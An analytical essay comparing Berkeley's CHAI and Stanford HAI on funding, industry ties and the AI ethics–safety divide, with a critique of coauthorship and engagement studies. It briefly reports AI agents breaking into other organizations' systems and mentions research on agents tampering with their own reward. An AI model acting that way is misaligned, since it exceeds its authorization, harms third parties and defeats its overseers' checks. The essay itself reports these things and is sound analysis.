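A connection with HAI indicates very little about what someone studies, unless they are one of its leaders. Stanford University's directory, *Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI)*, lists 254 people. One is a zooarchaeologist who studies colonialism by examining how people butchered animals.

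Grants are a better guide to the institute's priorities. Its largest grants fund interdisciplinary teams through the Hoffman-Yee program, named after the philanthropists Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee. In November 2026, seven teams won $500,000 each for the first year, a total of $3.5 million, for projects in medicine, science, law and education, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*. Teams can compete for up to $2 million more. None of the four fields is control of advanced AI, bias or accountability, though a law project could easily concern AI governance. In its call for proposals, Stanford HAI expressed particular interest in scientific discovery, education and robotics, according to its *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*.

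These grants can't show whether the concern at HAI's September panel had affected HAI's budget, because teams had to submit their letters of intent by 28 January, almost six months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems. The next round will be a fairer test.

The smaller grants are just as varied. In April 2026, 29 of 272 applicant teams won seed grants, sharing $2.17 million, or about $75,000 each. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) describes the applicants' fields as ranging from science and health to religion. Much of what HAI funds is the use of AI in other disciplines, which neither the ethics camp nor the safety camp has much of a position on unless it causes problems.

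### Safety and ethics elsewhere on campus

Some of Stanford's safety research happens outside HAI. Kochenderfer also co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety with Clark Barrett, a computer scientist, and Grace Gao, another professor of aeronautics. The Stanford center is separate from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that issued the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and CHAI lists him among its alumni.

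The Stanford center uses "safety" in a sense closer to aviation's than to either camp's. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists its staff's subjects as the governance of AI agents, the validation of autonomous systems and decision-making under constraints. Russell's favorite model for regulating AI is the certification of aircraft, which a few Stanford engineers know at first hand, including Kochenderfer, who has a background in collision avoidance.

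The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which Paul Edwards has co-directed, deals more directly with catastrophe. It has ties to other groups. Stanford Brainstorm's *People* describes Max Lamparth as a postdoctoral fellow of the initiative, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for International Security and Cooperation, who was joining a group of Stanford doctors to present research on AI safety.

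Stanford also has a student group, Stanford AI Alignment. A July 2023 Washington Post article about elite schools' fixation on an AI apocalypse was largely about students like its members. It described wealthy donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, paying to draw students into AI safety. Li was telling reporters that same year that other risks were more urgent, but a reader who knew Stanford only from the article would have placed it firmly in the safety camp.

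Berkeley also has people outside CHAI who work on AI policy and the social effects of algorithms. Brandie Nonnecke founded the CITRIS Policy Lab, directs a program on online harms and co-directs the university's AI Policy Hub, which trains researchers to develop rules for AI. The philosopher Niko Kolodny designed a course on what happens when algorithms replace human judgment in social decisions. Hardt and Abebe did some of their work on fairness as Berkeley professors, though both now work in Germany.

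All four are CHAI affiliates, so the fairness and accountability work outside the center still has ties to it. Micah Carroll, one of Russell's doctoral students, was in the Policy Hub's first group. He also co-wrote a paper on the harms of increasingly agentic algorithms for FAccT, one of the main AI ethics conferences. Because of that venue, the paper would count as AI ethics under the method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to sort papers.

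### The size and sources of the money

Around 2020, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five, according to its leaders' message in Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Stanford HAI had a network of more than 400 scholars by May 2026.

About 95% of CHAI's known funding up to June 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. It had given more than $17.1 million by then, according to the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds just over $120,000.

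Stanford HAI has more kinds of donor. Its *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* lists individuals, philanthropic organizations, industry partners and government grants. The institute also has what it calls an "extensive industry affiliates program", and donors have endowed professorships and fellowships.

By May 2026, HAI had reported $60 million in cumulative grant funding, about three and a half times what Open Philanthropy had given CHAI by 2022. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and HAI's figure excludes other costs, such as endowed chairs, while CHAI's covers salaries and students as well as research.

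Funding for HAI's grants is more concentrated than its list of donors suggests. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* puts the Hoffman-Yee program's total at $27.6 million. If the $60 million in HAI grants includes that sum, a gift from one couple has paid for nearly half of it. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and was an early backer of OpenAI.

### Donors who share CHAI's purpose

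Critics of research funding call it "capture" when a funder's interests determine what researchers study and what they ignore, often without anyone giving an order. In CHAI's case, the worry is that donors who already fear extinction are paying for research that treats extinction as a priority. Russell and his staff leave the center open to this criticism when they write that it depends on "gifts from independent donors who share an interest in achieving its objective".

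The donors may be independent of the technology companies, but they have ties to each other. Founders Pledge, which advises people on where to give, recommended CHAI based on research by current and former staff of Open Philanthropy. It disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. Andrew Critch, a part-time research scientist at CHAI, also supports the work of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of this is improper, but a second recommendation adds little if it comes from the same experts as the first.

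Founders Pledge also thought CHAI especially valuable because it could give a controversial subject "academic legitimacy". A critic could say that the donors were buying respectability for a view they already held.

A sympathetic donor may also ask too few questions. Founders Pledge credits CHAI with a proof that its approach leads to systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". That deference depends on a correct reward formula and a person who judges well. The researchers stated these conditions, but the account that reached donors left them out.

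Russell warned about losing control of AI in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI, which is good evidence that donors didn't give him his opinions. The center has also been open to criticism of its main idea. Neth presented his case against guaranteed deference at a CHAI workshop, and Carroll helped write the paper arguing that human preferences are the wrong target. The center's work also goes beyond what a donor interested only in extinction would want. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Stray argued that social media platforms should be liable for harm they contribute to, whatever type of algorithm they use.

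The charge is harder to answer when it concerns the whole field. Donors probably didn't change Russell's mind, but their money helped him fund and train 25 to 30 doctoral students in one year, while someone with equally good arguments for a different priority might have trained three. Over time, that affects which problems the field has experts in, even if those students are all free to disagree with Russell.

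### Technology companies and Stanford HAI

The concern at Stanford is that technology companies influence research. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became a prominent critic of the industry, wrote about this influence on academic AI research in general in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argued that recent progress in AI depended on data and computing power that a few large companies controlled. Academics who wanted to work at the leading edge therefore needed those companies' resources, which gave them a reason to avoid questions the companies would dislike.

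HAI's ties to industry include its affiliates program, Hoffman's gift, and one of its Distinguished Fellows. Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) lists a senior vice president of Google AI among the 2020 fellows. The list also includes Yoshua Bengio, who later joined Russell in supporting SB 1047, so HAI was not choosing fellows for their loyalty to Google.

Stanford HAI's researchers have also published a lot of work that reflects poorly on companies. The Transparency Index gave Meta and xAI poor scores. In May 2026 the institute publicized a large study of hiring software in use, which found that the software can produce racial bias and reject the same people repeatedly. Stanford HAI would be unlikely to promote either the index or the study if companies controlled it.

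This evidence is stronger against a crude version of the charge than against Whittaker's argument. A researcher can criticize what Meta discloses about a model and still depend on companies like Meta for models to study. Stanford's merger gave HAI its own computing cluster, Marlowe, which should reduce that dependence. Landay argues that universities differ from AI companies because they publish openly. Open publication lets outsiders check results that might favor a donor, but it doesn't show them which studies nobody proposed.

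Fei-Fei Li, who has a new job at AMD, also co-chairs HAI's advisory council and advises Stanford's president on research, partnerships, education and student careers across all seven of the university's schools. If Stanford decides to replace Marlowe, one of the people advising its president on AI would be an executive at AMD, which sells the kind of chips Stanford would need.

Universities have ordinary ways to handle this, such as disclosure and keeping Li out of decisions that affect AMD. Landay runs the institute, which also limits Li's influence over its grants. Li's opinions are harder to separate from her job. She opposed SB 1047 two years before the AMD deal, and many academics with no company to sell gave the same reasons she did. If she gives those reasons for opposing a similar bill in 2027, people will find it harder to believe she has no others, and a rule about purchasing can't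 do much about that doubt.

CHAI has industry ties of its own. By the author's count, seven of the 22 alumni on its list work at Google, OpenAI or Meta, several of them on safety. Working there may be the best way to make those companies' systems safer, but it also means that a CHAI doctoral student who criticizes a company may be criticizing a future employer. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

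Some donors support people on both campuses. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, runs the AI2050 fellowship. CHAI's Emma Pierson has held one, as has HAI's Yejin Choi, according to Stanford University. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* also includes Hendrycks and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped map the divide between ethics and safety papers. A university that refused money made in the technology industry would lose these fellowships, and CHAI would also lose its largest donor.

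## Do the two labels mark the ethics–safety split?

Donors who made their fortunes in technology fund research at both Berkeley and Stanford, so funding alone doesn't show whether the two labels mark the split between AI ethics and AI safety. One view is that they do, because CHAI and Stanford HAI differ in the risks they worry about, their methods and their funders. On another view, the labels distinguish a specialised technical program from a university-wide institute, and the two would differ even without any dispute over AI ethics. CHAI may also belong to the safety camp and HAI to neither, because prominent people in AI ethics distrust academics with close ties to industry.

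### Different fears, methods and donors

Roytburg and Miller drew up two lists of keywords to separate safety papers from ethics papers, and the lists come close to describing the two institutes. The safety list includes "corrigibility", "shutdown problem" and "formal verification", all central to CHAI's goals. The ethics list includes "participatory AI", "job automation" and "AI in healthcare", which are subjects that Landay, Brynjolfsson and Li address.

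Russell also helped to define the safety field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) began part of their review of safety research from 11 highly influential papers. Russell co-wrote at least three of these, including the first paper on assistance games. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared the safety and ethics fields, they found that the safety papers almost never included methods for involving affected people, which Landay wants designers to use at his community level.

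In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) offer an account of how donors, fears and methods became linked. They studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI's progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities have joined people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority) into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

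They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers on the community's forums. The books, the career plan and the papers all came from the same circle, though nobody told the student what to think.

CHAI has ties to this community, since nearly all its known funding up to 2022 came from donors associated with effective altruism. But Ahmed and her colleagues describe only the safety side, so their study can't show that ethics researchers form a second community of the same kind, or that HAI would be part of it.

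CHAI is also unusual among AI safety groups because it is part of a university laboratory and publishes at ordinary machine learning conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

CHAI's students don't all stay on one side of the split either. According to Russell's 2023 progress report, a safety workshop gave graduate student Rachel Freedman and a coauthor an award for analysing AI risk. Within the same year, the group Women in AI Ethics named Freedman a rising star.

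### What the co-authorship figures measure

The labels can mark a split only if the ethics and safety camps are separate. Roytburg and Miller reported in December 2025 that over 80% of collaborations stay within one camp.

The researchers collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so papers with only safety keywords scored 1, those with only ethics keywords scored 0, and those in between were "mixed". They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

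Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together. The share of links that joined authors from the same camp, known as homophily, was 83.1%. It would be about 50% if people chose coauthors without regard to camp, so the separation looks large.

However, 51% of those 4,564 established authors are mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics. Another 27% are purely safety authors and 22% are purely ethics authors. It therefore matters a great deal how mixed authors are counted in the 83.1% figure.

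Roytburg and Miller describe homophily as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This can't be right under their own definitions. A paper that two people write together counts towards both their scores, so someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have written anything with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. The two groups would have no links between them, and homophily would be 100%.

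Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are to other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are to other ethics authors. At those rates, for every 1,000 links between safety authors, there would be about 361 links between the camps and 773 between ethics authors. Links within a camp would then make up 1,773 of 2,134, or 83.1%. That total leaves no room for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned at least some mixed authors to one camp or the other. Someone with six papers on safety and one on fairness might count as a safety researcher, and that person's links to other safety researchers would then be evidence of insularity.

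Some of the homophily is also automatic. If two students write only two papers, both together and both about adversarial attacks, they must get the same label, because it comes from the papers they share. Their link shows that coauthors write about the same things, which would be true in any field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this automatic agreement along with any real preference for one's own camp. A better test would label each author in a pair of coauthors using only papers that the other didn't help to write. It would also be useful to know the homophily of two neighbouring specialities whose researchers don't dislike each other, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

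They also counted how many steps it takes to get from one author to another through coauthors. Two people who have written together are one step apart, and two who only share a coauthor are two steps apart. The table shows the share of author pairs within a given number of steps of each other.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
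| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In Roytburg and Miller's data, 16.9% of cross-camp pairs connect within five steps, compared with an average of 19.3% for pairs within the same camp. This gap of 2.4 percentage points is statistically significant at five steps but not at seven. Roytburg and Miller emphasise the larger gap between 16.9% and the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. Same-camp pairs also fall below that random figure, which probably includes many mixed authors, who are better connected than either camp.

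Ethics authors are also harder to connect with each other (15.0%) than with safety authors (16.9%), which would be surprising if they formed a tightly closed camp. They may be several small groups that publish at the same conferences but otherwise have little to do with one another.

The study's warning about fragile bridges largely reflects a pattern common to most networks, where a few prolific people connect everyone else. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but they would still lie on 52.9% if the labels were shuffled. Only about five percentage points of this concentration are related to safety and ethics.

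The camps are probably still somewhat separate, but much less than the "over 80%" figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller didn't analyse universities, so their study doesn't show where the separation lies. Adding authors' affiliations to the same data and counting how often researchers at CHAI and HAI co-author papers with the other camp would test the labels far more directly.

CHAI appears in one place in the study, unexpectedly as ethics literature. Roytburg and Miller cite a 2025 article on regulation by CHAI's Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, and used it to help choose their ethics keywords. Those keywords include "AI regulation", so a paper by Russell on his barrier before release could count as ethics. The safety keywords include "red teaming", or attacking a system to find its faults, so a Stanford paper on legal protection for outside testers could count as safety.

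### Silence more than hostility

Coauthorship doesn't show what researchers think of each other's work. To study that, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the full text of 3,536 ethics and safety papers on how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two.

The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Of the 163 papers not classed as disengaged, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their differences, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to reject the other's approach (1.48% against 0.34%), which fits Häggström's impression that most of the calls to step back came from the ethics side.

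The exact counts are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores matched the model's only moderately. The match improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check. Still, the broad result would hold even if many of the scores were wrong, and it isn't surprising, because someone writing about how an image classifier handles noisy labels has no particular reason to discuss injustice.

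Ethics and safety researchers engage with each other most often over value alignment, the question of whose values a system should have and how it can learn them. Learning people's preferences or rewards was a subject of about 25% of the papers meant to connect the fields and 37.5% of those rejecting the other side, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. That subject is very close to CHAI's main one. Although CHAI describes itself as a safety center, it works on the question that ethics researchers are most likely to care about and fight over.

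### A technical program and a university-wide institute

CHAI and HAI could differ simply because CHAI is a specialized research center and HAI is a university-wide institute, even if there is no feud between them. A fusion laboratory and a university-wide energy institute would also have different methods, donors and staff. The laboratory would employ plasma physicists, while the institute would employ economists, lawyers and historians.

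Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review supports this view by showing how technical the safety literature is. They searched two academic databases up to 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, then added 117 by following up 11 influential ones. They read these papers, kept 383, and sorted those into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, such as an agent that tampers with its own reward, and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and that treating it as the study of extinction drives away people who could contribute.

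Their search made that result more likely. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is bound to turn up papers about noisy data. They also left out the online forums, where the community that Ahmed and her colleagues describe holds much of its discussion. Both studies use the name AI safety, but one is about a technical literature and the other is about a social circle. CHAI is connected to both the literature and the circle.

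Only about 10% of the 383 papers in the review presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, which also weakens the idea that the safety camp relies on proof and the ethics camp on trials. Most safety researchers build something and test it, as Stanford's researchers do, so Russell's insistence on proof sets CHAI apart from much of the safety camp.

The evidence is better for a divide over research on people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked people whether their work was mainly technical (32), sociotechnical (26), about governance (25) or normative, meaning about values and principles (10), rather than whether it was safety or ethics. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less and collaborated across disciplines less often.

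Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that covers both safety and ethics. Its attendees are presumably somewhat interested in the other side, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. But many of the technical researchers complained about colleagues who reduce a complicated harm to one number, so they weren't simply hostile. The most common obstacles to studying people were a lack of time, money and participants, which would affect a small center more than a large institute with its own grants program.

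This difference in scope doesn't fit the two institutes perfectly either. CHAI's Jonathan Stray ran a six-month experiment with thousands of social media users, which is far from pure mathematics. Still, the difference in scope explains what a conflict between the ethics and safety camps can't, including why HAI has experts on collision avoidance, why most of its grants have nothing to do with either camp, and why so few people at either institute write about the other side.

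CHAI's technical focus doesn't explain why it specialised in keeping control of machines rather than, say, detecting bias in lending decisions, which is also a technical problem. Russell chose control because he thinks losing it could be irreversible. To that extent, "human-compatible" does mark the safety camp, and a reader can learn much more about CHAI from that label than about HAI from "human-centered".

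The answer also depends on how broadly people define "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Stanford HAI's work on biased hiring software would then qualify, and ethics would be part of safety, even if the two groups still didn't feel that they were on the same side. Harding, who is at Stanford, and Kirk-Giannini find the definition appealing but say that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

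### What the ethics critics ask for

Stanford HAI shares many of the ethics camp's concerns, but the camp wouldn't necessarily count it as a member. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models. Two years later, the letter asking for a pause in AI development cited their paper as support, and they objected. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

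In their reply, published on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, they call for regulation (DAIR, 2023). Companies would have to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and document and disclose their training data and model designs. They would also be accountable for their products' output. Regulators would act against exploitative labor practices. The people most affected would have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

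Researchers at Stanford HAI have worked on some of DAIR's concerns. The Transparency Index scores companies on much of the information that DAIR wants them to disclose, although a company can accept a low score and carry on. Landay's community level involves affected people in designing a product but leaves the final decision to the designers, whereas DAIR wants those people to have a say in decisions about AI generally. The two groups would still disagree about power even if they shared more concerns.

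The critics seem closer to Russell than to Li on accountability. Russell supported SB 1047, while Li opposed it partly because it would have punished developers for what others did with their models. The resemblance is limited, because the bill dealt with catastrophes and would have done nothing for an artist or a gig worker.

Critics also object to the tech industry's financial influence on AI research. DAIR says that decisions about AI shouldn't be left to academics who are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a similar complaint from the special issue that published the study by Ahmed and her colleagues, which argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

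This could apply to HAI. When it launched in 2019, HAI planned to work closely with companies in technology, finance, health care and manufacturing, according to the health-technology site HIT Consultant. Speakers at the launch included Bill Gates, Jeff Dean of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research.

But DAIR's statement doesn't name HAI or Stanford. The claim that leading ethics critics see HAI as too close to industry rests on general remarks like these, not on a published judgment of the institute. The remarks would also apply to CHAI, whose largest donor got its money from a co-founder of Facebook. Kate Crawford, a critic of the industry, spoke at the same HAI launch as the executives, so at least one such critic thought the institute worth engaging with.

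HAI is therefore probably not part of the ethics camp. Its members don't share a position, which is a better reason to think so than its ties to companies. Some want the state to be able to stop a dangerous model, some defend open release, and many study subjects unrelated to the dispute.

### Contacts between the institutes

Neither institute is known to have called the other a rival, though one may have done so, since the two must sometimes compete for students and donors. Contacts between them are easier to find.

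The Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik spoke at the launch of Stanford HAI. A guest talk is weak evidence, but HAI also made Russell a Distinguished Fellow, which is a closer tie. HAI named a "Center for AI Safety" among its first partners, presumably the one at Stanford, because the San Francisco nonprofit of that name didn't exist yet. Researchers from Berkeley and Stanford have since worked together on social media experiments, the proposal for evidence-based AI policy and California's report.

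Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied AI safety as a closed community, also has ties to both universities. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, she earned her doctorate at Berkeley and was a pre-doctoral fellow at Stanford HAI.

In January 2025 a large international group published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks for governments. Its authors include Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford. Roytburg and Miller cite the report as an example of the split because they think it concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias and fairness. If they are right, Stanford researchers helped to write a document that belongs to the safety camp. Either way, a person's university was a poor guide to whether they would put their name to it. But with so many authors, shared authorship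 shows only that they could all accept the text, not that they would rank the risks in the same order.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell heads, is a more deliberate attempt to bring the camps together. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants at its 2026 conference. They chose it because, unlike the main ethics conferences, it attracts many technical safety researchers, and because it draws people from companies, nonprofits and governments as well as universities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as an example of efforts to build a mixed community.

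A skeptic might suspect that a safety researcher has only added the word "ethical" to the association's name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can use the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. The survey can't rule this out, because Bo and colleagues also recruited elsewhere and looked for people from underrepresented fields, so their mix of participants doesn't reflect the association's. Checking whether papers at the association's conferences have authors from both camps would be more informative. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their study with the association in mind, want it to hold joint sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so a researcher could attend the whole conference and hear from only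 one side.
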